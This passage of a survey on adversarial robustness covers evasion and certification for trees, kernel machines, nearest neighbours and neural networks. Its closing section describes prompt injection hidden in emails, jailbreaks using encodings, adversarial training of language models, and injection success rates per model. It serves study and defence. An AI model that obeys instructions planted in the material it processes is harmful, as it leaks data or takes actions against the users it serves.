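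### Proving that a tree model will hold

An exact solver can also certify predictions, because no attack with a budget below the minimum perturbation can succeed. But finding the exact minimum may take too long, as it did for the hardened trees, and a defender often needs to know only whether an attack can succeed at one budget.

*Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) describes a check that takes less computation. The verifier works out the range of values that the attacker could give each feature, then follows every branch of every tree that those values could reach. If more than half the trees can return only the original prediction, the attacker can't change the majority vote.

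In the three-tree example, an L∞ budget of 0.01 lets the attacker set the first pixel anywhere from 0.07 to 0.09 and the second from 0.04 to 0.06. Both trees vote "2" across these ranges, so the prediction is certified. At a budget of 0.03, the first pixel can reach 0.11, so only the second tree is certain to vote "2" and the prediction is not certified.

The check never certifies a prediction that an attacker within the budget could change, but it can reject a safe one. Suppose one tree votes "6" when a pixel is above 0.10 and another votes "6" when the same pixel is below 0.06. The attacker can make either tree vote "6", but not both at once. The check evaluates each tree separately, so it counts both votes as available to the attacker. An exact analysis has to consider combinations of leaves across the trees, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of trees.

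Calzavara and colleagues point out that even an exact certificate for one input guarantees nothing about nearby inputs, which might just as easily have been in the test set. In their example, a tree has robust accuracy of 0.7 on one set of points and 0.4 on a very similar set, because more of the second set falls near the tree's thresholds. They propose a stricter measure called *resilience*, which requires that the model classify the test input correctly and that the attacker be unable to change its decision on that input or any other in a chosen neighbourhood. In the example, resilience is 0.4 on both sets.

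The calculation starts by finding regions of the input space in which no attack within the budget changes the model's answer. This analysis uses only the trees, so it can be done once and reused for any test set. It finds only part of the safe region, so the resulting figures are lower bounds. The model's owner could also have it decline to answer outside the proven region and pass those inputs to a person.

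In experiments on public datasets, Calzavara and colleagues found that the choice of test set could significantly affect robust accuracy. For a malware detector, a high share of certified files in last month's sample is therefore weak evidence about next month's files, particularly if many files lie just outside an unstable region.

### Kernel machines

A kernel machine compares a new input with its training examples and adds up the similarities:

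f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Each xᵢ is a training example, αᵢ is its learned weight, and the kernel K measures similarity. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²), where the length scale σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖ / σ), has a sharp peak at each training example instead of a rounded one. Kernel SVMs, kernel ridge regression and kernel logistic regression all have this form but are trained with different losses.

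Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared kernel machines with neural networks on five image datasets and three tabular datasets. For each type of model, they kept the version with the best accuracy on clean validation data. They attacked the image models with two forms of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly follows the gradient while staying within the perturbation budget, and reported the lower of the two robust accuracies. They concluded that kernel machines are natively more robust than neural networks.

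Their most striking result is on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes. At an L∞ budget of 40/255, which lets the attacker change every pixel by up to about 0.16, Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% robust accuracy. LeNet, a small convolutional network, kept 28.0% after adversarial training (training on attacked inputs), and a fully connected network kept 20.1%.

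However, Yadav and colleagues had trained both networks to resist a budget of 16/255, and 40/255 is two and a half times that. Networks trained at the larger budget might have done better. A different measurement, which does not depend on this budget, does favour the kernel model. On 423 KMNIST images, the median change needed to fool kernel logistic regression was nearly twice that needed to fool either adversarially trained network. These were the smallest changes that an attack found, and smaller ones may exist.

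The result also applies to only one of the kernel machines. At 40/255, Gaussian ridge regression, the Gaussian SVM and three models with Laplacian kernels all had robust accuracy of about 16% or less, below both adversarially trained networks. (For the Gaussian SVM, the main results give 16.2% and the appendix 3.9%.) The next table uses KMNIST to compare some of these kernel machines with LeNet and WideResNet, a much larger convolutional network, all without adversarial training.

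| Model | Clean accuracy | 8/255 | 20/255 | 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 99% | 95% | 31% | 0% |
| LeNet | 95% | 87% | 58% | 4% |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 93% | 87% | 70% | 14% |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 92% | 85% | 63% | 12% |
| Laplacian SVM | 91% | 83% | 60% | 11% |
| Gaussian SVM | 93% | 83% | 50% | 4% |

At 8/255, WideResNet was the most robust of the six and LeNet matched the best kernel machine. At 20/255, the three Laplacian models were more robust than both networks. By 40/255, none of the six was much use. Results also varied by dataset, and on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the same four kernel machines kept between 51% and 73% at 8/255, while LeNet kept 27% and WideResNet almost nothing.

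Gaussian logistic regression classified 87.0% of unaltered Fashion-MNIST images correctly, compared with 90.5% for LeNet and 93.6% for WideResNet. This lower accuracy is a large loss for an owner whose model receives millions of ordinary inputs and very few attacks.

The advantage was also weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of classes. In four of the five, kernel machines beat fully connected networks by up to 4 percentage points. LeNet did about as well as the kernel machines under L2 and better under L∞. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, a Gaussian kernel classified only 63% of clean images correctly. A version that learned which combinations of pixels mattered reached 82%, but its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 36%, compared with 46% for the simpler model.

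The attack on tabular data respected limits on each feature and relations between features. On records of phishing websites, robust accuracy at the smallest budget was 31% for kernel ridge regression, 42% for a fully connected network and 64% for the feature-learning kernel machine. The network was the most robust at every budget on census records, while kernel ridge regression was the most robust on bank marketing data. These percentages cover only the attacked records that satisfied the limits, so different models' figures may not refer to the same records.

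Earlier work also conflicts on how robust SVMs are. According to Yadav and colleagues, Wang found in a 2021 thesis that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust. In 2017, Han and Rubinstein found that carefully reducing the smoothness of the kernel made Gaussian SVMs much more robust. The SVM that Li and colleagues tested on spam was fragile, while the one in the comparison with tree ensembles did best. A profile therefore needs to include at least the kernel, the length scale and the regularisation, because the label "SVM" alone gives the reader very little information.

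Yadav and colleagues found that shorter length scales generally made Laplacian ridge regression more robust, often at some loss of clean accuracy. The pattern was less regular for the Gaussian kernel. On three of four datasets, smoother kernels were less robust. This makes the success of Gaussian logistic regression harder to explain, since the Gaussian is the smoothest kernel they tested. The kernel tests used ridge regression, so perhaps the loss function or the training procedure makes the difference, but Yadav and colleagues offer no theory that would settle this.

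They acknowledge other limitations. They used only fairly simple datasets and, for images, budgets measured by L2 and L∞. Their main attacks were designed for neural networks and may overstate the robustness of kernel machines, though they think this is unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth losses. To check, they ran an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. This revealed masked gradients in random-feature models, which approximate a Laplacian kernel, but not in the kernel machines themselves. The detailed results for Gaussian logistic regression cover Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST (handwritten digits) but not KMNIST, where its lead was so large.

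Kernel machines can also be trained adversarially. Yadav and colleagues add a penalty for large gradients, measured in the dual of the norm used for the attacker's changes, as the formula for linear models suggests. The penalty made logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel more robust, but it increased training time on Fashion-MNIST from 30 seconds to about 24 hours. Adversarial training of the neural networks took about 15 minutes.

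### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples, finds the k examples closest to a new input and takes a majority vote of their labels. With k = 1 and a single stored example per class, it is a linear model whose boundary is the plane halfway between the two examples. The minimum L2 perturbation is the distance from the input to that plane. With thousands of examples, the boundary consists of pieces of many such planes.

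The choice of k affects how much influence a single unusual example can have. When k = 1, one mislabelled message in a spam filter's stored data creates a region where every input gets the wrong label, and a spammer only has to reach the nearest such region. When k = 5, the spammer needs an input for which at least three of the five closest messages have the desired label. Very large values of k bring in messages that have little to do with the input, so raising k indefinitely isn't a defence.

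A tester can find the exact minimum perturbation for a nearest-neighbour model with k = 1 by searching each region in which the nearest stored example belongs to another class. When k is larger, the regions depend on sets of neighbours, and the number of sets grows exponentially with k. Gradient attacks have difficulty here, as they do with trees, because a small change to the input usually leaves the vote unchanged.

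Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, got around this by replacing the vote with a smoother objective. Their attack selects nearby examples from the correct class and from another class, then moves the input away from the first group and towards the second while keeping the change small. The attack updates both groups as the input moves. They tested it on handwritten threes and fives, with 1,000 training images of each. The table gives the average L2 change each method needed.

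| k | Earlier gradient attack (1 minute) | New gradient attack (5 minutes) | Region-by-region search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.43 | 2.75 | 2.48 (exact, 30 hours) |
| 3 | 3.91 | 2.97 | 2.99 (approximate, 11 hours) |
| 5 | 3.98 | 3.09 | 3.25 (approximate, 44 hours) |

Raising k from 1 to 5 increased the change needed by about 12% under the new attack. This modest increase was smaller than the difference between attacks. At k = 1, the earlier attack overstated the average minimum by 39%. Someone who tested one classifier at k = 1 with the earlier attack and another at k = 5 with the new one would get 3.43 and 3.09, and would wrongly conclude that k = 1 was safer.

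These distances are large compared with those for the linear digit models. Demontis and colleagues raised a weakly regularised linear SVM's error to 96% with an L2 change of only 1. They used eights and nines and more training data, so the two experiments can't be used to rank the models fairly, but they suggest that nearest neighbours are worth testing properly.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers are often inaccurate on inputs with many features, so researchers have combined them with neural networks. The network turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, and the classifier compares those lists instead of the raw pixels. Sitawarin and Wagner tested three such defences with a new attack. None appeared more robust than an adversarially trained network, although all three could look robust under a weaker attack.

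## Evasion of neural networks for images, malware and tabular data

A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function between them. No formula gives the exact minimum perturbation needed to evade it. Over short distances, though, the gradient of its loss can be used like the weights of a linear model, which explains much of why image classifiers are so easy to fool.

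### Why small changes add up

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, start from an approximation. With a small budget ε, the best attack raises the loss by about

ε × ‖∇L‖_q

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and q is the dual of the attacker's distance. Under L∞ that is the L1 norm, as it was for linear models. Each pixel contributes very little, but the attacker chooses the direction of every change so that the contributions all add up.

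A single neuron that reads a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels takes 3,072 numbers as input. Developers usually start training with random weights of about 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, to keep signals from growing or dying out as they pass through the layers. For this neuron, that is 0.018. Changing every input by 0.01, up or down at random, moves the neuron's output by only about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker who gives each change the same sign as its weight moves the output by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.018, or 0.55. For a 256 × 256 image, random changes still move the output by about 0.01, but the attacker can move it by 4.4.

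The attacker's effect therefore grows with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this holds at the start of training for fully connected and convolutional networks that use the common ReLU function, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof does not cover residual networks, which have connections that skip layers.

They also tested trained networks, because training could have removed the effect. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information, and trained a similar convolutional network at each size. Accuracy was the same at every size, but the L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and the networks for larger images were easier to evade. A team comparing two models that work at different resolutions may therefore be measuring the effect of image size rather than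 architecture.

The enlargement test used a budget of only 0.08% of the pixel range. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 today is 8/255, or 3.1%, and the gradient at the original image is a less reliable guide over that distance.

### Adversarial training and its costs

If large gradients make a network easy to evade, training should keep them small. The standard method is adversarial training, which solves one optimisation problem inside another:

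min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that most raises the loss on each training example x with label y. In the outer problem, the developer adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on those altered examples. In practice, for each batch, the training program approximates the inner maximum with a few steps of projected gradient descent and then updates the weights.

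Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, for small ε, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked examples is approximately the same as adding a penalty of ε/2 times the dual norm of the gradient. In their tests on CIFAR-10, gradient penalties and adversarial training gave almost the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. Adversarial training also weakened the effect of image size, at first with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy was falling by the time the effect had nearly gone.

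Each step of the inner attack requires another forward and backward pass through the network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of ways to fine-tune image models, used ten steps and estimates that this takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. Developers can save time by taking only one step, but the model then learns from a weaker attack.

The second drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 184 robust models with standard models of the same architecture, or of a closely related one where he found no published figure.

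| Images and budget | Average loss of clean accuracy | Exact architecture matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |

ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-100 has the same small image format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The averages include models from as far back as 2018, and newer ones lose less accuracy. Bunzel took the standard accuracies from publications instead of measuring them himself, and the size of the loss depends on which baseline is used. For WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network common in this research, he gives 96.0%, while the leaderboard RobustBench lists a standard version at 94.78%. The most robust WideResNet-28-10 on that leaderboard classifies 92.16% of clean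 images correctly, which is 3.8 points below Bunzel's figure and 2.6 below RobustBench's.

That model also trained on 20 million synthetic images. Such images might also improve a standard network, in which case both figures understate the loss in accuracy.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so its early layers combine neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them. Around 2021, several researchers reported that transformers were much harder to evade.

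Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that these comparisons were unfair. A typical comparison put ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters, against a transformer with about 86 million, and the two were trained differently. They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters. After 100 rounds of ordinary training on ImageNet, ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 76.9% and DeiT-S 76.8%. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, DeiT-S was slightly more robust at an L∞ budget of 0.001 (22.1% against 17.8%), but both scored zero at 4/255.

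With adversarial training at 4/255, the transformer DeiT-S reached 35.50% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 26.41%. Bai and colleagues then replaced ResNet-50's ReLU function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with GELU, the smooth function that DeiT-S uses. ResNet-50's robust accuracy rose to 35.51%, essentially equal to that of DeiT-S.

Bai and colleagues describe GELU as part of the transformer's training recipe, but it is a component of the network. The experiment therefore shows that one small part of the architecture, not attention, accounted for the whole gap between these two networks, which doesn't make architecture irrelevant.

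The two networks were also trained differently. ResNet-50's training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and became unstable with strong data augmentation (randomly distorting and mixing the training images). Using the convolutional recipe lowered DeiT-S's robust accuracy under a 100-step gradient attack from 40.3% to 31.9%. With strong augmentation from the start, its robust accuracy under a five-step attack was about 4%, but increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten rounds raised this to 44%. A fair comparison therefore has to give each network a recipe that suits it, so there is some room to argue about whether both were equally well tuned.

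Bai and colleagues also tested attacks that place textured patches over up to 10% of the image, using networks without adversarial training. Under these attacks, the transformer DeiT-S classified 47.7% of images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 19.7% correctly. When they trained ResNet-50 with two of the augmentation methods used for DeiT-S, its accuracy rose to 52.4%.

Later comparisons disagree about which type is better. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* favours convolution. The researchers fine-tuned 40 pretrained models, with 5 to 90 million parameters, on six small image datasets using two kinds of adversarial training. They tested each resulting model on clean images, common distortions such as blur, and attacks under L1, L2 and L∞. ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, did best, averaging 66% across the 30 combinations of dataset and test. Hybrids of convolution and attention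 came second and third. The best model on each dataset was convolutional.

The choice of training loss affected that result. One of the two losses, TRADES, adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for differences between the model's predictions on the clean and attacked versions. TRADES helped convolutional and hybrid networks more than classic adversarial training did, but the two were about equal for transformers. The ranking also changed with less computing power. After 50 rounds of full fine-tuning, the best model that had been adversarially trained before fine-tuning ranked ninth. After five rounds, or when only the last layer was trainable, such models ranked in the top three places.

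In *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit with its own benchmark, the five most robust models are all vision transformers, but the benchmark left out some of the largest models and compared networks from several training methods and libraries. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) reports the opposite for the transformer ViT-B/16, which did worse under every adversarial training method tested. The researchers attribute this to noisy gradients in transformers. An unsuitable training recipe might also explain it, given how much a gentler start helped DeiT-S.

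The closest thing to a matched comparison of large transformers and large convolutional networks is a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, which gave both types similar adversarial training. *RobustBlack* (2024) summarises it as finding similar robustness. RobustBench's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, gives the networks' ImageNet scores at 4/255 as 59.56% for Swin-L, a transformer, and 58.48% for ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network.

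That difference of about one point is smaller than the difference between two published scores for what appears to be the same model. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 60.1% under AutoAttack for ConvNeXt-L, loaded through RobustBench. The paper's ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation than its three newer networks, so a gap between old and new architectures in such a set is partly due to training.

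A network's design details affect its robustness more than its type does. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) changed the *stem*, the first part of the network, which turns raw pixels into features. Using a few convolutions in the stem, instead of cutting the image straight into patches, made both transformers and ConvNeXts more robust, especially to L1 and L2 attacks that were not used in training.

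### How much training changes the result

The next table compares these architectural differences with differences in training, using RobustBench scores for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255 as of April 2026. WideResNet and PreActResNet are convolutional, and XCiT is a transformer.

| What stays the same | What changes | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | Standard training; best adversarial training | 0.0%; 67.7% |
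| WideResNet-34-10 | Adversarial training from 2018; best later method, with extra data | 44.0%; 62.8% |
| PreActResNet-18 | Fast adversarial training; a slower method with 100 million synthetic images | 43.2%; 58.5% |
| A 2021 method with 100 million synthetic images | PreActResNet-18; WideResNet-28-10; WideResNet-70-16 | 58.5%; 63.4%; 66.1% |
| A 2022 method for transformers | XCiT small; medium; large | 56.1%; 57.3%; 57.6% |

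Adversarial training makes by far the largest difference to robust accuracy. Even among adversarially trained versions of one network, the method and the data changed robust accuracy by 15 to 19 points, while using a much larger network of the same family changed it by about 8. The small PreActResNet-18 trained on 100 million synthetic images had robust accuracy 14 points higher than the larger WideResNet-34-10 from 2018.

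Models tested on ImageNet show a similar pattern. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists two versions of the transformer Swin-B, trained with different recipes, with robust accuracies of 56.16% and 38.30%. That 18-point gap is far larger than the one-point gap between Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L.

The CIFAR-10 list on RobustBench doesn't show whether transformers are weaker, because it can't separate the effect of attention from the effects of better methods and more data. The best XCiT, a transformer, ranks 44th. Most of the models above it are WideResNets, on which researchers have spent years improving their methods, and many of those trained on tens of millions of synthetic images. RobustBench does not count synthetic images as extra data, so a model listed as using no extra data may have trained on 300 million more images than the model next to it.

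"Adversarially trained" is also a poor description by itself. Several defended models on the list score below 2%, including one WideResNet-28-10 at 0.00%, no better than the standard version. Some high scores fell under stronger attacks. One network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% when testers added an attack transferred from a related model. Bunzel names a different model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, but RobustBench lists that model's best-known figure as 73.10%, which puts it second.

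A few networks come with certificates of robustness. One five-layer convolutional network on the list has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. However, it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, which most owners would find too low to be usable.

### Larger networks and more data

The top-ranked model on CIFAR-10 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by Bartoldson and colleagues. They trained WideResNet-94-16 with 300 million synthetic images, compared with 50,000 images in the original CIFAR-10 training set. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. Their smaller WideResNet-82-8 reached 71.59% robust accuracy.

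In 2021, WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10% with 100 million synthetic images. In 2023, another group reached 70.69% with the same network and half as many images, made with a better image generator. The training also differed, but the result suggests that a team should ask where synthetic images came from as well as how many there were.

Scaling up seems to help only modestly once the training is good. Bartoldson and colleagues gained three points over the 2023 result with a larger network and six times as many synthetic images, and an attacker could still fool the model on more than a quarter of the test images. No newer model had overtaken it on RobustBench by April 2026. Bunzel notes that the leaderboard's most recent model dates from 2024, so its lead may reflect a lack of submissions as much as a limit on progress.

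On ImageNet, scaling has mostly meant using larger networks such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, identifies the computation needed to generate attacks throughout training as the main obstacle to scaling further. For fine-tuning on small datasets, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* found that larger networks did better, but the gain depended on pretraining. Moving from medium-sized to large networks improved the score by 43% after ordinary supervised pretraining but by only 12% after adversarial pretraining, where the medium-sized networks were already strong.

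### Malware

A malware author has fewer options than someone altering a photograph. If he can only add features, as in the Android experiments by Demontis and colleagues, the sum of all absolute gradients overstates what he can do.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose two detectors each give a malicious app a score of 1.2, where any score above zero means malware. Their gradients for this app are as follows.

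| Feature | In the app already? | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | Yes, needed | +3 | +1 |
| Reads contacts | Yes, needed | +2 | +1 |
| Contains an advertising library | No | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Asks to use the camera | No | −0.5 | −1 |

The L1 norm of the gradient is 6 for detector A and 4.5 for detector B. An attacker who could change every feature would need to change each by 0.20 to evade A and 0.27 to evade B, so A is easier for this attacker to evade. A real malware author can only add the last two features. Adding both lowers A's score to 0.2, and A still classifies the app as malware. Adding the advertising library alone lowers B's score to −0.3, and B classifies the app as benign.

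For the same reason, the trees' poor results on handwritten digits are weak evidence of how boosted trees compare with networks in malware detection. The random forests' better results on Android malware also don't establish that a boosted-tree detector would resist evasion better than a well-trained network if the attacker could search against each directly.

The two kinds of detector also often use different inputs. Tree models usually work from a summary of the file, such as its size, the functions it imports and counts of certain strings, while some networks read the raw bytes. Bytes added at the end of a file become part of such a network's input, but they affect a tree model only if they change the summary. For a fair comparison, the tester makes the same kinds of edits to the file for both detectors, checks that the malware still runs, and only then computes each model's input. Altering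 the features directly might produce attacks that no malware author could carry out.

### Tabular data

The fields in a tabular record must be consistent with each other. If a loan applicant asks for a smaller loan, for example, his monthly payment changes too, and a record in which the two disagree is invalid. An attack that ignores such rules may count a record as a success even though the bank's software would reject it, which makes the model look less robust than it is. An attack that applies the rules poorly may miss valid changes that would fool the model, making it look more robust than it is.

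*TabularBench* (Simonetto and Ghamizi, 2024) benchmarks more than 200 neural networks for five uses in finance, healthcare and security. It adapts seven defences from image classification and tests the models with CAA, which combines a gradient attack with a search. This suits tables because a gradient attack is fast but has trouble with whole numbers and categories, while a search can try those values one by one. The benchmark covers only deep learning, so a bank can't use it to decide whether to replace its boosted trees with a network. In the smaller comparison by Yadav and colleagues, the most robust model changed from dataset to dataset, which is a reason to test on the bank's own records.

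Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative. The best known is TabPFN, a transformer for small tables. It takes the labelled training records and the new record together as input and makes its prediction without updating its weights. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) studies attacks that alter the new record and defences that use the labelled ones. It also describes TabICL, which can handle up to 500,000 records with 500 features.

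Another of these models, APT, is trained on synthetic tables generated to be increasingly difficult for the model. Its developers call this adversarial training, but its purpose is to help APT deal with unfamiliar datasets, and it isn't evidence that APT resists evasion.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, on 49 classification datasets with ten random seeds each. Some conditions corrupt the training data, and others transform the features. The next table shows four of the feature transformations.

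| Condition | TabPFN | XGBoost | Fall for TabPFN | Fall for XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.854 | 0.828 | – | – |
| Cubic transformation | 0.848 | 0.828 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Soft exponential transformation | 0.810 | 0.796 | 0.044 | 0.032 |
| Rank transformation | 0.756 | 0.737 | 0.098 | 0.091 |
| "SVD hide" | 0.796 | 0.758 | 0.058 | 0.070 |

TabPFN has a higher average score than XGBoost in every row, and the researchers conclude that it dominates under every attack. But it was already 0.026 ahead on clean data, and its score fell slightly more than XGBoost's in three of the four conditions. Under the rank transformation, the 95% confidence interval for its lead runs from −0.014 to +0.051, so the two may be equal. The falls in the soft exponential row are approximate because that row leaves out one dataset. An owner who wants the higher score after these changes would choose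 TabPFN, while one who wants the smaller fall would usually choose XGBoost.

Neither result is much evidence of how a model would perform against a determined attacker. A fixed transformation changes every record in the same way, whereas an attacker looks for the change that works best on his own record. A model can handle fixed transformations well and still fail against an attacker, just as a standard image classifier can tolerate random noise and have zero accuracy under AutoAttack.

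## Evasion and prompt injection in language models

A language model receives text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Some developers turn language models into classifiers, such as spam filters, which an attacker can evade like any other classifier. Others use models that follow instructions in ordinary language. An attacker can also misdirect these models by adding his own instructions to the material they process.

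### Language models as classifiers

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turned language models into classifiers by replacing the part that picks the next token with one that outputs a class. They then attacked the classifiers by adding 10 or 25 tokens to each text.

Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't simply follow the gradient in small steps. GCG, the white-box attack in these tests, uses the gradient to shortlist single-token swaps, tries them, keeps the best one and repeats. BEAST, a black-box attack, builds its added text one token at a time, keeping several candidates at each step. The attacker's budget is the number of added tokens and the amount of computation.

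Otherwise, the measures used for image classifiers apply here. Attacks can also transfer between models, and Vassilev and colleagues note that some attacks found on models with public weights work on closed models.

### Instructions hidden in data

Suppose the owner of the spam filter replaces it with a general-purpose language model told to summarise and file new emails. The model receives the owner's instructions and the text of the emails through the same channel. In an attack called *prompt injection*, a spammer writes instructions to the model in an email, and the model may follow them. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands that someone has entered as data.

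The spammer writes the whole email and can even put the instruction in a part that people don't see. The email doesn't have to resemble any original, so there is no perturbation to measure or limit. Testers instead report an attack success rate for a stated number of attempts. They define success as an action by the model, such as sending a file to the wrong person.

NIST lists evasion under predictive AI and prompt injection under generative AI, where it separates direct from indirect attacks.

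| Attack | NIST identifier | Who carries it out | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | NISTAML.022 | Someone who controls an input | A wrong class or number |
| Direct prompt injection | NISTAML.018 | The system's main user | Output or tool use that the owner forbids |
| Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 | A third party who controls a document or web page | Leaked data, false answers or harmful actions, often at the user's expense |

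A *jailbreak* is a direct attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's output. Some systems belong in more than one row. If the owner asks a chat model to answer only "spam" or "legitimate", the spammer can choose misleading words, as he would against any filter, or tell the model which answer to give. (Poisoned training data and retrieval stores can also misdirect a model, but those attacks are forms of poisoning.)

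### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers can train a model to prioritize the system owner's instructions over the user's, and the user's over any in a document or website. During training, they show it conflicting instructions from these sources and reward it for following the one from the higher-priority source. Two models with the same architecture can therefore differ greatly in how often they follow injected instructions.

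The model learns this ranking from examples, so it may not apply the ranking to unfamiliar attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe jailbreaks that use an encoding or a less common language that the model can interpret but its safety training didn't cover. A more capable model may be able to interpret more of these encodings and languages.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. (An *agent* is a system in which a model chooses actions, such as opening a web page, and then reads the results.) A large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times, so its size is a poor measure of its variety.

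### Size and adversarial training

Howe and colleagues tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on six classification tasks. Without adversarial training, larger models were harder to evade on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to evade than one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

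Results were similarly mixed for the newer Qwen2.5 models, with larger models somewhat more resistant to attack on film reviews but no more resistant on spam. Accuracy on clean inputs would not have revealed these differences, since even the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of clean emails correctly.

Adversarial training had a much clearer effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues prepared 200 new attacked examples against the current model and trained it on a mixture of attacked and clean texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given success rate but more computation in total, because each round required more. Larger models that began with an advantage kept it but did not increase it.

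The protection depended on the kind of change used in training, as it did for the boosted trees that Kantchelian and colleagues hardened. Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack. When the attack inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, the larger Pythia spam filters kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. When the tokens went at the beginning, no model size was reliably protected, although Howe and colleagues ran that test only once for each model.

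They also compared the computation spent on attack and defence. For a given model, the attack computation A needed to keep a 2% success rate grew with the adversarial training computation D roughly as

A ∝ Dˢ, with s below 1

If s were 0.5, doubling the training compute would mean the attacker needed only 1.4 times as much compute. Larger models started from a better position, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if the trend continues. This extrapolates from tests of classifiers against a few attacks.

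Howe and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models would refuse harmful requests under attack. Larger models were consistently more robust, which they think is because the models had already had safety training. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation it took to break Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the benefit of size varied with the type of attack. A team therefore can't infer a model's robustness from its parameter count.

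### Comparing current models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 has the broadest comparison of any 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests). It uses the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers. Competition participants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks that worked across many models.

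PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* ranks 22 models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, using attacks based on ones the company has found in real products. It reports results at k = 5, which presumably means that an attack counts as successful if any of five attempts works.

| Model | IPI, 15 attempts | FrontierBreach, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
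| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |
| Grok 4.5 | – | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

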